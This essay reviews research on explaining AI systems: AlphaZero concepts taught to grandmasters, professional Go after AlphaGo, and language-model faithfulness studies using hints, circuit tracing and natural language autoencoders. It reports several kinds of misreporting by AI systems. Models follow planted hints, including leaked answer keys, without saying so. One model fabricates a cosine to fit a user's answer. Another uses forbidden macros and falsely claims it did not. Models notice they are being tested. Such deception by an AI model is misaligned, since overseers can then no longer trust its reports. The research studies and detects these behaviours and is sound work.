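Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless emerged in the network during training. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev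 and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another player solve a task. They assume each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, meaning a list of weights, v, with one weight per value.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Both versions came from late in training, but one was clearly stronger and would be expected to score about 68 percent in games against the other. The ideas that separated them were therefore ones that AlphaZero had learned late, and were likely to be complex. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces one preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Let z_t⁺ be the network's internal values after t moves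 of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the values after t moves of a rejected line. The method looks for a v with few non-zero weights such that

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t.

The concept is then at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the rejected ones. If the preferred line kept giving White more space, for example, v might pick out the internal values that track space. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

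Many of the resulting candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another AI could learn them. The student was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. As a control, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its play much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

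The researchers next filtered the candidates for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and as many from grandmasters' games, through the network. In one late layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and those from human games along 7,857. A candidate passed if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number from human games. This eliminated 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2 percent of the original ones.

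These percentages do not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because the discarded candidates included ideas that people already had. The novelty filter also compares only games, so it may count an idea as novel when a grandmaster knows it but rarely gets to play it.

### Four grandmasters before and after

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues thank them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, but the published scores are anonymous.

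Each player received three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried about four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
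| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square. It first placed the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into chasing it away with a pawn, and that pawn move weakened the shelter around the king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and comes out ahead only because that pawn has moved. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

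Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could try to hold on to an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does.

### How strong the evidence is

If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The results for individual concepts provide somewhat more evidence. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too low. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of changes with this pattern and average has a standard error of at least 0.3. Even at 0.3, the gain would be more than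 twice its standard error. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have learned only that the answer was usually a strange-looking move, which would have helped them with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players look for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters the solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games before the final puzzles, but they made this comparison only with the AI student. They assigned puzzles randomly to the first and last rounds, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one round could easily have been harder by chance.

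The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the last round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

### Using a concept without being able to state it

The players never saw a name or description for any concept. Their comments show that they understood many of AlphaZero's plans, but they commented on one position at a time, and the researchers did not score whether a player could say what a concept's puzzles had in common. The researchers also struggled to put this into words. They describe the concept behind the bishop move as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive goals, but warn that this description may not capture the concept's depth.

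The grandmasters therefore learned to predict more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions, perhaps without being able to state the concepts involved. Such knowledge could help a loan officer notice when a decision was unusual for a particular network. But the officer could not write it into a lending policy, and could teach it to a regulator only through examples.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tried to put a chess program's plans into words. They used Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, to find the best moves in 100 puzzles against several possible replies. Language models turned these plans into written advice, which was then tested on other players. Language models given the advice played better than those without it, but usually not as well as those given the plan as a raw list of moves and replies. Listing the relevant concepts,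 such as "fork" or "king safety", mostly helped little; a familiar concept can describe a plan correctly but be too vague to follow.

Cui and colleagues report that the written advice was also useful to human players. They quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that people can still disagree with chess programs but "have lost the ability to explain why".

### Professional Go after 2016

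No one designed an experiment to teach professional Go players what AlphaGo knew, but their games show how they changed after it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a later program that plays better than any person:

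quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would give a 60 percent chance of winning and the player's move 57 percent, the quality is 97.

Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. These novel moves began to occur earlier in the game. They improved by 1.11 percentage points in the chance of winning, compared with 0.60 for familiar moves. Novel moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than familiar moves in comparable circumstances, and the gap shrank to 0.09. These gains are small for a single move, but each player makes 30 of the 60 moves analyzed.

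Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized the machine's moves. The roughly 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99 percent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the data, dated just before the change, so that copied moves would no longer count as novel, but novelty still rose by about the same amount.

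Professional players clearly copied some of the AI's moves. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large dataset of professional games, found that after 2016, agreement with AI moves rose steeply in the first 50 moves of a game and much less later on. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study and play these new sequences. Shin and colleagues' tests show that memorizing the machine's best moves cannot explain all of the improvement, but players could also have memorized its second-best moves, or learned a rule of thumb without knowing why it works.

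AI's effect on the variety of openings may have been smaller than it seemed at the time. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on creativity among people and machines, AI caused only a modest and brief disruption compared with four centuries of recorded games. Variety peaked in the early 1980s and began to decline long before AI could beat professionals. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding, since players can choose better moves without using a wider range of openings.

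### Whether AI taught players to handle complexity

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) asked whether professional players had learned to leave more of the board unsettled at once. They represented each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. To measure the links, they placed an extra stone at random and used KataGo to estimate how the likely ownership of each area changed. Two areas are strongly linked if they are near each other and their likely ownership tends to change together.

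The researchers measured "strategic tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows as more areas depend on one another. Two areas joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, while three areas all joined by such links have a tension of 2. For each period, the researchers averaged the tension at each move and added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

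They applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, in four-year groups of about 150 games. Tension increased over time (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). The R² measures how closely a straight line fits the 12 group averages, so it does not mean that the date explains 64 percent of the differences between individual games, which vary far more than the averages.

General improvement is an unlikely explanation, because tension otherwise falls as players get stronger. Beginners create a lot of it by fighting over every stone. Professionals also didn't adopt simple habits of the AI programs that played in computer tournaments, such as placing stones further from the previous move. After 2016, professionals sustained nearly as much tension as Leela Zero, a strong AI program, but they still made more errors as a balanced game became more complicated. The AI programs' error rates seemed to stay low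 throughout.

The timing fits the paper's title less well. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a high level. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around 2008, but those programs were still weaker than top professionals and probably taught them little. AI may have accelerated a change that had already begun for other reasons. Shin and colleagues have stronger evidence for an effect of AI, because move quality rose abruptly after decades of little change.

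### Scoring explanations on new positions

People can find an explanation convincing even if it is useless for the next case. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) therefore score explanations by whether the ideas in them carry over to positions the explainer has not seen.

In one experiment, language models had to explain the difference between two moves, one of which Stockfish preferred, in each of 100 positions from master games. Each model was given four later positions in which the better move had preserved an advantage and four that followed the weaker move. It had to propose a "motif", a yes-or-no property written as a short program, that was present in the first set and absent from the second.

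The test used 24 new positions in three groups of eight. Positions in the first group preserved the advantage, and those in the second followed the weaker move. Those in the third followed the better move and then a mistake that lost the advantage. The motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" can distinguish the first two groups perfectly just because of how the game happened to continue. But the pawn is still on d6 after the mistake, so the motif fails on the third group.

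Language models did badly when Press and Golubev asked them for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 percent, often because their answers described where particular pieces were. The researchers then had each model propose 100 general motifs, one at a time, and tested the motifs on 200,000 positions. They kept those that were more common when the player to move was winning, and selected up to three to explain each move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5 percent. All eight models in the study improved, and the method also worked in Go.

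Even the best of these scores is low. A program that answered "yes" or "no" at random would average about 35 percent, since it would get roughly half of each group right and its worst group would usually be a little below half. Real motifs can do worse because they often give the same answer for a whole group. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they do not show that any method explains most moves.

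Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from the two methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9 percent of 232 choices, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the preference could be due to chance. Two players who judged the same pair of explanations agreed only 63 percent of the time. If titled players disagree this often about which explanation is better, an institution cannot rely on one expert's impression of its system's explanations.

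Press and Golubev state that their score does not test whether an explanation matches the program's internal reasoning. A high-scoring motif can predict which positions are good and teach people about chess even if Stockfish chose its move for unrelated reasons.

### Human concepts in shuffled chess

A network can also seem to have learned a human concept when it has learned something narrower. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start. Players cannot rely on memorized openings, but ideas such as control of the center still apply.

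The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Experts selected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers then used ordinary chess positions to train probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect a concept from the network's internal values. They tested the probes on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

With the most accurate type of probe, detection accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent for knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, and from 77.2 to 72.9 percent for center control. Accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three types of probe, by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues summarize this as a drop of 10 to 20 percent, which overstates most of their results.

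They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns and does not understand the concepts. The results also fit a less dramatic explanation, that the network represents the concepts in Chess960 in a somewhat different form, which probes trained on ordinary chess miss. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, at closer to amateur level, so shuffling the pieces may disrupt its processing of the position as a whole, including these six concepts.

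The probes were also less accurate in later layers. Their accuracy was typically 70 to 85 percent in the early layers and 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Schut and colleagues likewise found signs of unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's late layers. Networks may therefore represent a position in fairly human terms in their early layers and in less human terms closer to the decision, though a simple probe can also miss a concept that the network represents in a complicated way.

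Either explanation of the Chess960 results would matter to a lender. Suppose its analysts find a group of nodes that tracks "unstable income" among last year's applicants. If the labor market changes, the same nodes may track something else, making the analysts' translation wrong even though the network hasn't changed. The analysts would need to test the translation again on the new applicants.

### Fixed rules, a known goal and a passive teacher

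The rules of chess and Go stay the same (Chess960 changes only the starting position), so a concept that helps a player today will still be valid next year. In lending, the relationship between a borrower's finances and repayment can change, so a network's concept might no longer be useful by the time loan officers have learned it.

Everyone also knows that AlphaZero's goal is to win and that it plays better than its students, so it makes sense to count a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matches AlphaZero's. Loan officers who learned to match a lending network could be learning its mistakes, or a preference for borrowers who are profitable because they pay late fees. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including Move 37 and several cases in which a system exploited a badly specified goal. They argue that the same learning process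 produces both kinds of surprise. In chess, the result of the game distinguishes a brilliant move from a bad one, but a lender may wait years to learn whether an unusual loan was a good idea, and even then may not know what the system was trying to achieve.

The chess experiments also depended on access that outsiders rarely have. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internal values, its search results and earlier versions from its training. A regulator with black-box access could use Press and Golubev's method, which needs only the program's moves and evaluations, but would learn little about how the program reached them.

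Finally, AlphaZero had no influence over what the grandmasters were taught. The researchers chose the concepts and puzzles, and the program gained nothing if the grandmasters misunderstood it. An AI agent that helped select its teaching examples, and earned more reward when people approved of its decisions, might favor examples that made those decisions look sensible. Officers could then score well on every test the agent helped design and still be wrong about how it treats applicants who weren't in those tests.

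## Experiments on whether language models' explanations match their workings

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so their concepts may be easier to translate into human terms than those of AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. They can also describe their own reasoning, whereas AlphaZero cannot answer questions about its moves. If a bank asked a language model why it had refused a loan, the model would answer in familiar words. Researchers test whether such answers are true by changing what a model reads and checking whether its explanation reflects the change, or by examining the computation behind the decision.

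### Slipping a hint into a question

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two language models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. They counted how often a model that followed a hint acknowledged it in its chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public.

Each model first answered 498 exam questions without a hint, then answered them again with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another was that the model had picked C in an earlier conversation. Others put the wrong answer in a tag that looked like part of the dataset, described it as the one the grading software would accept, or presented it as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key.

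If a model answered B without the hint and C with it, Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness rate is then

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers, so a few of these switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rates were mostly higher. The table lists them as percentages, first as measured by a keyword search backed up by a panel of three other models, then as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

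| Model | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
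| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

### Why the rates vary so much

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in one study and 74.8 percent in the other. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the later hints were more explicit, that the judges applied different criteria, and that the model itself may have changed. The two figures therefore don't show that models' explanations have become more faithful.

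The choice of judge matters most for the professor hint. The rate was 97.3 percent with the keyword search, which accepted any mention of the professor, and 53.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion, promises an independent solution, and then argues for the professor's answer would pass the keyword search but could fail with the stricter judge.

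By the stricter measure, models acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints from unauthorized access but only 35.5 percent of those about their own earlier answers. They acknowledged breaking rules more often than yielding to social pressure. Model size had little effect on how often they acknowledged hints.

Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A loan applicant who received only the final answer would learn much less about what influenced it than an auditor who could read the reasoning.

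### What an unmentioned hint proves

*Lie to Me* and similar studies count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning it. Similarly, a student might glance at a neighbor's answer, then find a sound argument for it and be convinced by that argument. The student's written reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still have contributed to the answer.

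Researchers can test whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer by altering it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later experiment in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after 70 to 85 percent of the chain.

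Training can make models' explanations less faithful to their workings. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. A developer who rewards only results may therefore get a system that performs just as well but explains itself less accurately.

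An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that the text may reveal misbehavior even if it does not match the computation. A lender needs a less complete account to be warned of fraud than to learn exactly why an applicant was refused.

Monitors also need to compare what a model writes with what it does. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which a manager reviewed two traders and divided 2.0 units of capital between them. The same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, played every role. When the firm's founder attached consequences to poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares grew from 0.55 to 0.85. Yet the manager explicitly threatened to take capital away in only 0.3 percent of its messages. The word list used to count threats missed some, and the gap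 did not grow steadily with pressure. When a review was clearly positive or negative, its tone usually matched the change in capital, so the manager's reviews understated its decisions more than they contradicted them.

### From nodes to features and paths

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its computation. This is difficult because a single node in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for more readable units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced part of the network with a more interpretable component.

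The substitute has 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. It represents the output y of a layer's nodes as

y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e,

where each a measures how active a feature is, each d is the contribution that feature makes, and e is whatever the features fail to capture. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then calculate how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer, and keep the most important links. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, proposes a path from the question to the answer.

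Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph describes the substitute model, so they also tested the path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

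This is a narrow kind of understanding by Brunnermeier's definition, because the account correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. The account also used ordinary human concepts.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer "95" at once when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running side by side:

- *A rough estimate:* features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
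- *An exact last digit:* features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But the graph showed the same estimate and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues say the two methods differ because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its way of adding emerged as training adjusted its weights to improve predictions.

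The schoolbook account is harmless here because anyone can check the sum. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the model might fail, because the schoolbook method works for every sum. A bank given a textbook reason for a refused loan would have the same problem, and it could not easily check the result.

The researchers' own account of how the model adds held in unexpected contexts. The last-digit feature was also active in lists of academic citations, for example when the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the new feature's label.

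The graphs can also distinguish honest reasoning from reasoning that starts with the answer. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated the root, and it kept to the correct answer when the user suggested a different one. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but the model could not calculate that cosine directly. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the suggestion changed, the model's reasoning changed to match. Because the model was faithful on one problem and unfaithful on a similar-looking one, an average faithfulness rate may be a poor guide to whether it was faithful in a particular answer.

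### How much of a model tracing can explain

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean they can explain a quarter of the model's behavior, because they chose the prompts and judged their own success, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also does not explain why a model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another. In the cosine problem, for example, it showed how the model used the suggested answer but not why.

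Their medical examples include a clear case and an unclear one. In the first, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fitted another diagnosis it had represented. In the second, a man had symptoms that suggested heart failure, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was really comparing diagnoses. A hospital would probably want an explanation more in the second case.

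Reading a graph takes a trained researcher one or two hours, plus time to verify the result. That is practical for investigating a disputed decision but not for reviewing thousands of decisions a day.

### Turning internal activity into English

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, points out that features and graphs are complex and themselves need interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe internal activity in ordinary sentences.

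Their method uses two models. The "verbalizer" receives h, the list of numbers that represents Claude's internal activity at one point in a text, and writes a description. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers measure success by

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean).

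A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the description to be readable, so the two models could in theory develop a private code. The researchers discouraged this by first training both on summaries in plain English. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. None of these changes hurt the reconstruction much, which suggests the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

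The verbalizer's descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English questions during Anthropic's tests. They mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found independent support for the descriptions in questions translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

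### Thoughts missing from the chain of thought

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report a case from the system card (the developer's public account of its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are stored shortcuts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. The verbalizer described reasoning about how to mislead a grader, but none of that reasoning appeared in the model's own text.

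A toy experiment tested whether such descriptions pick out real causes. Opus 4.6 read instructions that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference between them to the model's internal activity. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. The original behavior was fragile and did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

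The researchers also used the tool to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the tool's descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5 percent of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate for a sample of ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent.

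Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same. Strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised it. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but it does not give the probability that a model thinks it is being tested.

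### When the gist is right and the details are wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four verbalizers that Anthropic released for other companies' models. Another language model read only the verbalizers' descriptions and answered questions about the source texts. It classified features such as topic and tense correctly 79 to 86 percent of the time, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. Yet the source texts contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the individual claims in the descriptions.

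One text gave a musician's stage name and real name. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but then gave several names that did not appear in it.

Lek and colleagues compared each claim only with the preceding text, so if a model planned to end the next line of a poem with "rabbit", a correct description of that plan would count as unsupported. The high rate of unsupported claims therefore does not show that most of what the verbalizers report about a model's thinking is false. No similar test exists for claims about the model's thinking, which an auditor would care about most.

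Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more accurate than those giving names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three other models, they found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

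*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes the problem to the reconstruction test, which checks only that a description contains enough information to regenerate the activity. A description with the right gist can score well on this test even if some of its claims are wrong. The remedy that worked in the paper's experiments was to train the model under study so that simple tools could read chosen facts from it.

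*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by how well they match a model's internal activity. As a check, it substitutes activity from another text to see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stayed the same, the phrases would reflect the list of candidates and not the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared original models with versions that had learned to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases. Developers also use such tools to look for objectives planted in a model.

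### Several explanations for one network

A faithful explanation is hard to recognize partly because more than one explanation can fit the same computation. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas. An explanation that the model reasoned in two steps would be partly right, and so would one that it recalled the answer directly. The researchers found parallel paths like these in nearly every prompt they studied.

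Researchers have also proposed several accounts of how networks do arithmetic. In one, networks place numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock. Another describes a different procedure, nicknamed "Pizza". In a third, networks use no single procedure, only a large collection of rules of thumb. These accounts come mostly from different networks, so each may be correct for the networks it was based on.

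Better evidence comes from training verbalizers for the same model from different starting points. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which such verbalizers reconstructed the model's internal activity about equally well but gave descriptions that differed in plausibility, so the reconstruction score could not identify the better explanation.

Lek and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen. If μ is the average of all the activity that fits a description, the smallest possible reconstruction error is

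2 − 2‖μ‖.

Suppose the activity is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Without a description, the four directions average to zero, so the error is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but those two directions also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The description is true and informative, yet it gets no more reward than an empty one. Lek and colleagues devised a form of training that rewards such distinctions, and it slowed the growth of unsupported claims without eliminating them.

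This resembles Quine's problem of rival translations, but researchers who can intervene inside a network can sometimes find a test for which the explanations predict different results. Replacing Texas with California inside the network was such a test, because a model that relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin would still have answered "Austin".

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, studied a model's written reasoning together with its internals. They translated the model's activity at each layer into the words it was likely to produce, and tracked how these changed over the chain of thought. In faithful reasoning, words tied to the question remained prominent and words about checking became more common. In unfaithful reasoning, words tied to the question faded early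 and words about explaining and reporting became dominant.

A simple classifier trained on these patterns reached an average balanced accuracy of about 75 percent for one model and 74 percent for another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples, so guessing gives 50 percent. A language model that judged only the text averaged about 58 percent for the first model, so the internal evidence helped considerably. However, the classifier did much worse than average on one set of biology questions.

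An accuracy of 75 percent is too low for finding rare failures. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 explanations, 100 of them unfaithful, with a detector that classifies both kinds correctly 75 percent of the time. It will catch 75 unfaithful explanations and wrongly flag 2,475 faithful ones, so about 97 percent of its warnings will be false.

### Asking the model to teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that models should take an active part in explaining themselves. A model would keep track of what a person knows, notice confusion and adjust its explanations. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could discuss its ideas with a chess player, set puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them, which is help the grandmasters in the earlier experiment did not have. Conversation could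 also build on the new words for machine concepts that Hewitt and colleagues have tried to teach.

In introducing its tracing research, Anthropic argues for examining a model's internals because talking to a model can reveal only so much about how it works, just as people do not know all the details of how their own brains work. The addition example supports this. More conversation might have produced a clearer explanation of carrying the 1, which would have taught a student a good method but left them with a false belief about how the model adds. A model that adapts its explanations to a listener may also learn which ones the listener finds convincing.

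Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suited to high-stakes situations and deceptive models, because it depends on cooperation and may miss important behavior. They suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. They present no experiment that tests this proposal.

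Evaluation is also difficult, because each conversation depends on the person as well as the model. The chess experiments suggest handling this by scoring people on new cases after the conversation ends.

### Ordinary decisions and rare ones

A bank could use the hint experiment to study its everyday lending. It could change one fact, such as the postcode, in thousands of applications and record how often the decision changed and how often the explanation mentioned the postcode. This would give a reasonable estimate of how faithful the model's explanations were about postcodes for similar applicants. It would reveal little about an influence that nobody thought to vary, or about a type of applicant who appears once in 10,000 files.

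Tools that read internal activity can reveal influences that nobody suspected, but the computation they require limits how much they can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a verbalizer that writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, to describe the activity at a single token. They consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts of long tasks are often longer.

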